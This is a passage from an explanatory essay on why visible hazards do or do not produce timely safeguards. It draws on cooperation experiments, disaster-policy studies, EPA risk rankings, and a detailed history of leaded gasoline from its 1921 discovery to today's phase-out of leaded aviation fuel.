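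However, the reaction was often useless. Of the 474 players who moved immediately after their first hit, 185 paid to move to another house in the same village, where the risk was identical. Only a little over a quarter of all those hit went to the safe village. The alarm didn't last, either. About a third of all participants were hit three or more times, so any of them who fled to safety after their first hit must have come back. Staying in a risky village wasn't always a mistake, since for half the game the risky villages paid almost as much on average as the safe one. In the other half they paid 25% less, and players still chose them 48% of the time. But the bonus for the whole session was only about $2.50, so some players may have gambled out of boredom.

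An earlier result from the same game suggested that news of disasters makes people bolder. In an article for UNSW (2015), the psychologist Ben Newell reported that players who learned about disasters in every village took more risks than those who learned only about their own house or village. He suggested that a full record mostly reminds people that nothing bad usually happens. But the effect did not appear when Newell and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 242 people in a registered replication, with methods fixed in advance, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The game therefore no longer gives much reason to believe the idea, though it may still be right in some settings. Newell cited research after the 2011 Japanese tsunami in which people the tsunami had not affected became less worried about the wave heights that warrant evacuation.

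### Avoiding a shared loss

Many technological dangers require several parties to pay for protection together. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) based on this problem. Six people start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they know from the start.

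The fair share is €2 a round. Suppose all six players have paid it for nine rounds, so that the fund holds €108 and each player has €22 left. In the last round, five players put in €2 each, bringing the fund to €118. If the sixth also pays €2, the group reaches the target and she goes home with €20. If she pays nothing, the group falls €2 short, and with a 90% chance of disaster her €22 is worth €2.20 on average, so she should pay. But her best choice depends on what she thinks the others will do. If she expects somebody else to put in €4, she can keep her €2. If she expects two others to pay nothing, she would expect even her maximum of €4 to be wasted.

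The chance of disaster also determines whether reaching the target is worth it at all:

| Chance of disaster if the fund falls short | Each player's result if all pay €20 | Average result if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Unlike the failures in the bottom row, those in the top row make no financial sense, because every player would have been better off if the group had succeeded.

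In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) allowed players to communicate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Players started with €31 each and contributed by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

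When the threshold is known, the sensible plan is for everyone to buy 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, and finish with €32.50. A player who skips the five expensive chips saves €5 but puts the group below the threshold and finishes with €22.25, so nobody gains by breaking a pledge as long as the others keep theirs. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the two that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

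The incentives and the results both changed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. A chip was therefore worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it. Groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the disaster and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

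The same arithmetic suggests that an expensive chip is worth its price only if the warning narrows the range of possible thresholds to less than about 16 chips. In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, no group succeeded when the range was 20 chips or more, but four in ten groups did when the range was 10.

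In real life, though, a precise warning usually arrives after a period of vagueness. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of such a warning with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, using a ten-round game much like Milinski's. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

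| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups reaching $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

The difference between known and uncertain thresholds held up. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. But with only ten groups in each row, the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups with the narrow warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety for $22 per person.

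These games cast doubt on the first proposition, that adequate safeguards arrive in time against conspicuous dangers. Every player knew about the disaster, knew what would prevent it and could afford to help. Many groups still failed, because paying was a bad deal for each person acting alone. Better information helped when it changed that calculation, and knowing where the threshold lay helped much more than knowing how bad the disaster would be.

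The success rates in these games are not forecasts for governments. Hurlstone and colleagues' players earned about $20 on average, half of it for showing up, and unlike ministers they had no voters or legislature to satisfy. The games were easier than real negotiations in one respect, because no player profited from the disaster or could pay a lobbyist to dispute the threshold. But governments can change the payoffs, which the players could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it saves by letting others do the work, joining is in its interest even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

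## What comparisons across many hazards show

Players in these games stood to lose a few dollars. Real disasters are a harder test of whether conspicuous harm leads to safeguards, and researchers can compare hundreds of them instead of picking the memorable ones.

### After floods and earthquakes

In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN plan for reducing losses from natural disasters. They graded their own progress on 22 tasks, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, used these grades to test whether disasters bring reform. For each of 85 countries, they compared the rise in the average grade between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the country's disasters in the first period, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected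 and economic losses, each relative to what was normal for that country.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those that had suffered unusually badly reported no more than the rest. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for example, both had economic losses several times their usual level. Chile's grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the sample. Japan's didn't change, although its disasters included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant.

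Japan also shows the study's main weakness. The grades are officials' opinions of their own countries' work, and an average over 22 tasks can miss a large reform. Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, but that would barely change the average. The comparison also covers only a few years, so it can't show whether earlier earthquakes contributed to Japan's building codes. Every country in the sample had at least one disaster in the first period, so the study had no disaster-free group for comparison.

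*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Nearly half of the measures dealt with a kind of disaster that had struck the region in the previous five years. But the number and severity of disasters explained little of the difference between cities, and deaths had no general effect on how many measures a city took. Greater economic losses were associated with more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and merit-based government, nearly all of them rich. The researchers suggest that expensive disasters may mobilize powerful businesses, while victims' groups have less influence.

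Cities that had more disasters also took fewer measures against hazards that had not recently struck. A city that keeps flooding may build flood defences and put off its plan for heat waves. Similarly, the refinery deaths in 1924 drew attention away from exhaust fumes.

These data have problems too. The cities volunteered their reports, and 482 of the 549 are in high-income or upper-middle-income countries. The database doesn't record when a city first adopted a measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters thought to have prompted them. Counting measures also gives a sea wall the same weight as a leaflet.

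These two studies are fairly good evidence against the idea that harm brings protection by itself, but weaker evidence about cases where there is a culprit and a known fix. In some ways, it should be easier to get protection from natural hazards than from technological ones, because the cause of the damage is obvious and no industry sells the hazard, although developers may fight limits on where they can build. It is discouraging if disasters don't reliably bring protection even there. But technological hazards are easier to deal with in other ways. A government can ban a chemical or order a redesign, and a company that causes an explosion is easier to blame than the weather. US airlines, which did improve after accidents, had specific faults to fix and a strong financial reason to fix them. Neither study measured attention directly, and the harm they measured is only a rough guide to how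 much notice people took.

### What voters reward

Politicians may have little to gain from preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1% more relief nationwide over a four-year term, about $122 million, would gain about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for communal work such as clearing debris.

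Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending went up in counties that had suffered more damage, but preparedness spending did not.

This matters more because preparedness appears to be a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it saves about $15 in disaster damage. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. The protection lasts into later terms, but the value of the saving falls by about a third each term, assuming that the protection wears out by 6% a year and future savings are discounted by 4% a year. Counting those later terms brings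 the total to roughly $15.

That figure is often repeated without its uncertainty. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and if governments do the most urgent ones first, the next dollar will save less. Even the bottom of the range is a good return.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think Healy and Malhotra drew the wrong conclusion about voters. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. They cite an earlier survey in which the median respondent, asked to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, gave 48% to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the federal government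 gave it about 6%.

It is easy to say you favour prevention in a survey, and this survey did not use a random sample. But Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they passed as often as other measures. They argue that politicians get no electoral reward for prevention because voters rarely hear about the spending, whereas relief arrives when the media are already covering the disaster. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Both papers could be right, since a politician gains no votes from prevention if voters never hear about it, even if they would have been grateful. If Gilens and colleagues are right, though, the problem is that voters don't notice the safeguard, and more alarm about the danger would do little to change that.

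A big enough disaster can increase public support for safeguards for a while. Early in 2005, experts were already calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". The state's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, and supporters cited Katrina to argue for the measure. In New Orleans, 30% of residents late in 2006 named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large drop.

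After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

### Money and danger

Public attention can also lead governments to spend money on the wrong hazards. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk each still posed. They compared their rankings with opinion polls and the agency's priorities. The public worried a lot about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, but not much about indoor air pollution or global warming. The agency's programmes matched the public's worries better than they matched the experts' rankings. According to a later summary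 by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, hazardous waste sites were getting plenty of attention and federal money despite their relatively low risk, while indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the officials thought more dangerous, were getting far less.

GAO attributed part of the mismatch to the law. The EPA works under a dozen or so environmental statutes, often with different standards, and can't easily move money from one problem to another. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blamed public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. A statute produced by a burst of concern can keep directing money to the same problem long after the concern has faded. This helps with enforcement and upkeep (step 5) but hurts efforts to address hazards that never drew such concern.

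There are two good objections to the EPA's comparison. First, the rankings were officials' judgments, often based on thin data. Second, the officials ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place, and the agency acknowledged that its own attention might be keeping some of those risks low. A dam may pose little risk, for example, because the town spends heavily on maintaining it, and the risk would rise if the town stopped. Whether money is in the wrong place depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each place.

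*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States and, where possible, converted the results to a common measure, the net cost of each extra year of life. The median was $42,000, but some interventions saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life.

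| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year saved |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |

By these figures, the typical toxin control cost nearly 150 times as much per life-year as the typical medical treatment. A follow-up covered 185 interventions that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years, or about $36,000 per life-year. According to *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a chapter of *Priorities in Health*, moving the same money to the more cost-effective interventions could have doubled the life-years saved.

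Tengs and colleagues didn't measure fear or attention, so their numbers can't show whether dread leads to expensive safeguards. It may play a part, since people in Slovic's surveys wanted the strictest rules for the hazards they dreaded, and chemicals and radiation frighten people more than blocked arteries do. But some of the least cost-effective measures address dangers that hardly anyone has heard of. One example, in Tengs's own account for NCPA, a free-market think tank, is the control of radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. It cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per life-year. Public outcry over phosphorus plants can't explain that spending. Perhaps a general fear of radiation led to strict rules that then applied to obscure sources as well, but that is a guess.

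The tables have other problems:

- The original 587 included any strategy that somebody had analysed, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The medians therefore describe a list of options, and they can't show where the country's money went.
- The figures come from many different analysts. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 earlier studies of health, safety and environmental programmes and found that they differed considerably in how they valued lives. Converting everything to life-years removes that difference, but it can't repair a bad estimate of how many people a chemical kills. The follow-up filled its gaps with experts' guesses.
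- A life-year counts only survival. A rule that prevents brain damage in children or saves a lake gets no credit for it. Disease Control Priorities, a reference work on global health that relies heavily on such ratios, accepts that cost per unit of health "can at best be only one consideration" in dividing up resources.
- Controls become more expensive as a hazard shrinks. The first filter on a chimney may be a bargain and the fifth a waste, so a high cost can be a sign of earlier success.

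These studies have also been used politically. LSU Law notes that *Unfinished Business* became a "cudgel" in the campaign to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections. Its rankings may still be right, but this is a reason to check who is quoting them. The EPA study is better evidence than the cost tables that public attention to a hazard brings money without matching it to the danger, because it compared public concern, priorities and risk together. The cost tables show that a mismatch, whatever its cause, can be very expensive.

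### How researchers choose their warnings

Studies of spending start with dangers that already have a budget, so researchers who want to learn what happens between a warning and a response have to collect warnings instead. Their results depend heavily on how they collect the warnings.

The European Environment Agency's editors chose the topics for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in environmental and occupational health. They looked for authors who had already studied each case extensively. All the authors worked from the same seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. This is a sensible way to get accurate histories but a poor way to find out how often warnings go unheeded, because people rarely spend a career studying a hazard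 that somebody dealt with promptly. The volume does include some hazards of that kind, and PreventionWeb counts five stories that show the benefits of a quick response.

To balance the first volume, its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but they received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner then looked for such cases themselves, searching the literature for phrases like "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their 88 cases came from a handful of works, including Mazur's book.

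To classify each case, they looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for one from a national agency. If neither existed, they did their own review of the journals. They usually did not call a case a false alarm if expert panels disagreed about it.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
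| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The controversy over the MMR vaccine shows how much the count of false alarms depends on the definition. A small 1998 study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Most people would call that a harmful false alarm. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable if the question is whether regulators overreact, but not if it is whether public alarm can be trusted. Including all 11 alarms that led to no regulation would raise the number of false alarms from four to at most 15. Hansen and Tickner accept that other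 researchers might classify the cases differently.

Even a genuine false alarm may have been worth acting on. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions in 1918. Vaccines had come too late in the epidemics of 1957 and 1968, so President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The campaign led to some deaths, but the 1957 epidemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. Judged on money alone, the programme was worth its budget if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing another epidemic like that one. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, which might have been better.

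### Disasters that never happened

Famous failures are a biased sample of technological dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people handle 60 of 100 real dangers early and 40 late or never. Suppose also that historians write about 80% of the failures, because these leave victims, lawsuits and archives, but only 5% of the early successes. They would then cover 32 failures and three successes. Someone who read every account would conclude that society handles about 9% of dangers in time, when the true figure is 60%.

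Adding famous successes doesn't correct this. Successes usually become famous because the danger was large and the rescue dramatic, so they provide little evidence about routine fixes, such as an engineer changing a valve after a worrying test. Optimists and pessimists can each find many true examples, and Schubert's claim that forecasters underestimate other people's efforts is hard to check for the same reason.

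An averted disaster can later be mistaken for a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, could form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 US regulators chose not to ban nitrites but to require lower levels, together with an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable carcinogens of this type. Two critics of regulation later listed the episode among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". In the better-known case of the millennium bug, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

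Healy and Malhotra describe a similar case, Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave towns grants to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound region around Seattle. The programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

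## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

Historians can follow the case of leaded gasoline through all five steps using surviving letters, contracts and a conference transcript. These records can show where a particular warning stalled, which averages over many hazards can't. The danger was conspicuous in the factories but hidden on the streets, so the case tests both propositions.

### The warning before the headlines

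Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison. In October 1922, months before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He reported serious poisonings in early production and expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets.

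*A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, traces what happened next. One official wanted experiments, but the director whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to DuPont, which was to make the additive. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that nobody had experimental data. He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923.

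General Motors later agreed to pay for a US Bureau of Mines study of exhaust fumes. The Bureau promised not to give progress reports to the press, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters, in case of leaks. In 1924 a new contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, formed to sell the additive, the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication.

### Bayway

The refinery disaster of October 1924 took place at Bayway, New Jersey, where five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead plant died within days and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Reporters and campaigners then uncovered deaths at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey, where more than 300 workers had suffered lead poisoning in two years. Workers called the Deepwater plant "the House of the Butterflies" because so many poisoned men saw insects that weren't there. Kovarik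 puts the deaths at 17 or more.

New York City, Philadelphia and many other cities and states quickly banned leaded gasoline. New York City's ban lasted more than three years, but most of the others were shorter. In a letter from Yale University (1925), the physiologist Yandell Henderson complained that New York State's Public Health Council had virtually approved sales again by early February.

Ethyl halted sales nationwide on 5 May 1925, little more than six months after Bayway. Howell, Chesley and colleagues reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) that distributors had supplied about 300 million gallons by then. If the halt had been permanent, it would be a good example of attention to a danger leading to a timely safeguard.

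### A fix for the factories

On 20 May 1925 Cumming brought companies, scientists and trade unions together in Washington. He told them that no federal law let him regulate tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government had such powers over food, and asked for a law that would extend them to tetraethyl lead. No federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards until 1970.

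Everyone at the conference agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop. The companies blamed careless workers and promised stricter discipline. The main dispute was over exhaust. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. Henderson had estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. He also told the conference that chemists at Yale knew of other ways to stop knock. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, accepted that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

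Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist from Ohio, answered that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for some poisonings to come to light. Few people knew he was also a consultant to Ethyl. He treated the absence of noticed harm as evidence of safety, which is reasonable for a poison that kills within days but not for one that builds up over years. Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

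The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report, if possible, by the following January. With so little time, the committee tested 252 men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers and garage workers using leaded gasoline | 134 |
| Drivers and garage workers using unleaded gasoline | 57 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

In January 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

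The committee acknowledged how little this proved. It had studied a small number of people for a short time, and it warned that wider use might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It had tested no children, who turned out to be the main victims. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the work, but the Public Health Service left further studies to the industry.

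Ethyl voluntarily adopted the committee's safety measures for handling the additive, and sales resumed. This was a *partial fix*, a safeguard that deals with the visible part of a danger and so removes the pressure to deal with the rest. On the school road, for example, the council might put a crossing guard at the gate, and parents would stop complaining even though cars still sped past the playground round the corner.

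The newspapers would probably have lost interest anyway, as Downs's cycle predicts, so the partial fix can't fully explain the silence that followed. But it did make the companies' position easier to defend. While tetraethyl lead was killing workers, anyone could see a reason to keep it off the market. Once handling was safer, opponents could object only to the exhaust, and nobody had measured its long-term effects.

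### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor hired by General Motors in 1924 to investigate its plants, gave the industry its longest-lasting argument. He told the conference that if anyone showed that exhaust was an actual hazard, distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, it would be wrong to throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this principle, known as the Kehoe rule, came to govern American policy on lead.

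The rule sounds scientific, and because false alarms do happen, it can prevent needless bans. It could work well for a product whose harm appears quickly, if independent researchers are looking for that harm and the company can easily withdraw the product. Leaded gasoline met none of these conditions, because the harm appeared slowly, the industry paid for most of the research, and each new engine designed for leaded fuel made withdrawal more expensive. If the additive was dangerous, the public would bear the damage until someone proved the harm.

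A New York hospital's medical director, who had treated survivors of Bayway, proposed the opposite rule: keep the product off the market until someone conclusively shows that it is harmless. Taken literally, that would block almost anything, since nobody can rule out every slow harm. The committee recommended a sensible compromise of allowing sales while continuing to study their effects with public money. Sales went ahead, as suited the industry, without the publicly funded research.

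Kehoe later ran the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped it, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe exposure to lead. According to Needleman's *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (2000), the prevailing view from 1926 to 1965 was that lead poisoned people only at high doses and that lead in the air was harmless. Most of the data came from Kehoe's laboratory.

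Measurement was an obstacle, as well as industry control. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that few laboratories could measure very small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Even independent researchers would have struggled to settle the question in 1930, though they could have started tracking the health of exposed people.

### Patterson and the new agency

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that the average American carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had treated the lead he found in apparently unexposed people as normal. Patterson countered that nearly everyone was contaminated, so comparing one group with another would hide much of the damage. Kehoe had given a hint of this problem at the 1925 conference,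 when he reported that lead had got into his control animals.

Patterson's work made the old consensus much harder to defend, but it did not supply the legal case for removing lead. The newly founded EPA assigned two recent recruits, Bridbord and Hanson, to draft a health-based limit. Their *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) explains that Patterson's results were hard to connect to a specific amount of lead in gasoline. The industry had also attacked him so heavily that Bridbord and Hanson feared a successful challenge to his studies would overturn the whole regulation.

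The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood. Critics found weaknesses in it. The agency changed its argument to emphasise lead in the dirt and dust near roads, which young children swallow when they put their hands in their mouths. It issued the final rule in December 1973, after an environmental group won a court order forcing a decision within 30 days. The rule was meant to cut lead emissions from vehicles by 60–65% between 1971 and 1980.

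The opposition was broad. Oil and lead companies said as many as 50 refineries might close. Only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rules. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare saw no firm evidence of harm, and some public health experts worried that a campaign against gasoline would take attention away from lead paint. Drivers were also queuing for fuel because of the Arab oil embargo. Bridbord and Hanson think they got as far as they did partly because colleagues expected them to fail and left them alone.

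A panel of the federal appeals court threw the rule out in January 1975. The full court restored it in March 1976, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Health or the catalytic converter?

Meanwhile, carmakers planned to meet new limits on carbon monoxide and smog with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins converters, so a separate regulation required nearly lead-free gasoline for cars that had them. Converters became standard on most new American cars from the 1975 model year.

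As a rough estimate, if drivers replaced a tenth of their cars each year and every new car needed unleaded fuel, half the cars on the road would have switched after five years. Even without a health rule, that would have achieved most of the rule's target for 1980, and the rest would have followed as people scrapped their old cars.

The timing also suggests that the catalytic converter led to the introduction of unleaded gasoline. The fuel had been on sale for years by 1979, and *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says there was no convincing evidence until then that fairly low exposure to lead reduced IQ. That year, Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms of poisoning. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes how those with more lead tended to do worse on IQ tests,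 on measures of language and hearing, and in classroom behaviour.

Still, the health evidence sped up the removal of lead from fuel for older cars and helped protect the rules when they came under attack in the 1980s. Joel Schwartz of the EPA showed that Americans' blood lead had fallen closely in line with the lead in their gasoline. Health was also a reason to act in countries that did not require converters. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, after local studies identified gasoline as the main source of children's lead exposure.

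In the United States, though, the converter was probably the bigger cause. Americans got rid of leaded gasoline largely because they wanted to get rid of smog, which, unlike lead, they could see. Bridbord and Hanson stress the rule they wrote, but by their own account it "almost did not happen". If converters had tolerated lead, the oil industry would have had far more reason to fight on, and the government would have had to win on health evidence that was still incomplete.

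The US federal ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Many poorer countries needed new refinery equipment to switch to unleaded gasoline, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) met resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. UNEP's partnership with governments and companies, founded in 2002, helped 86 countries to switch. Sub-Saharan Africa finished in 2006 and Algeria in 2021.

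### Counting the harm

In a US national survey in 1976–1980, white children aged three to five averaged 14.9 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), and Black children the same age averaged 20.8. The US now recommends follow-up for any child at 3.5 or above. The share of children aged one to five with more than 10 µg/dL fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002.

Less lead in paint and food accounts for some of the fall in blood lead. But the phase-out of leaded gasoline seems to have been the main reason, because blood lead dropped soon after leaded fuel sales did, and paint on old walls doesn't disappear that fast. In Shanghai, the proportion of children above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year of the start of the phase-out.

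*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the damage. It uses blood tests taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No national tests existed for earlier years, so it estimates blood lead levels back to 1940 from gasoline sales, based on how the two varied together from 1976 to 1993. It then converts these levels into lost IQ points, using an earlier analysis that pooled studies from several countries.

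"Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood" concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9. The IQ loss per unit of lead is greatest at low levels, so small exposures across a whole population add up to a large total loss.

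The published total of 824,097,690 lost IQ points is far more precise than the calculation can support. The figures for people born before 1976 assume that gasoline and blood lead had the same relationship in earlier decades. The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and other sources. McFarland and colleagues call gasoline the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, so it probably caused most of the loss, but their method can't determine its exact share. On the other hand, they left out everyone who died before 2015 or was born before 1940.

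Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes a follow-up by the same team that linked lead to more depression and anxiety, so IQ loss is only part of the harm.

Worldwide figures are rougher. UNEP says that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves $2.45 trillion. These figures rest on estimates of what would have happened if its use had continued, and UNEP published them to celebrate its own campaign. McFarland and colleagues also cite an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that 800 million children have high lead levels today. That number shouldn't be attributed to gasoline, because most of the exposure comes from poorly regulated industries, especially battery recycling.

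### Leaded fuel in the air

Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded gasoline. Those in the United States used about 180 million gallons in 2023, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). That fuel contained about 400 tons of lead, at roughly 2 grams a gallon, compared with 200,000 tons a year from cars in the early 1970s. The remaining danger is much smaller overall but concentrated around airports.

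Congress wants leaded aviation fuel eliminated by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Three unleaded fuels are at various stages of testing and approval. None can simply replace leaded fuel in every engine, and nobody yet knows whether pilots can safely mix them. The FAA expects to revise its plan in late 2027. Several states have considered their own laws, and the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) notes that bills for earlier bans failed in New Mexico and Washington.

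Selling unleaded fuel doesn't by itself end sales of leaded fuel. Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering unleaded.

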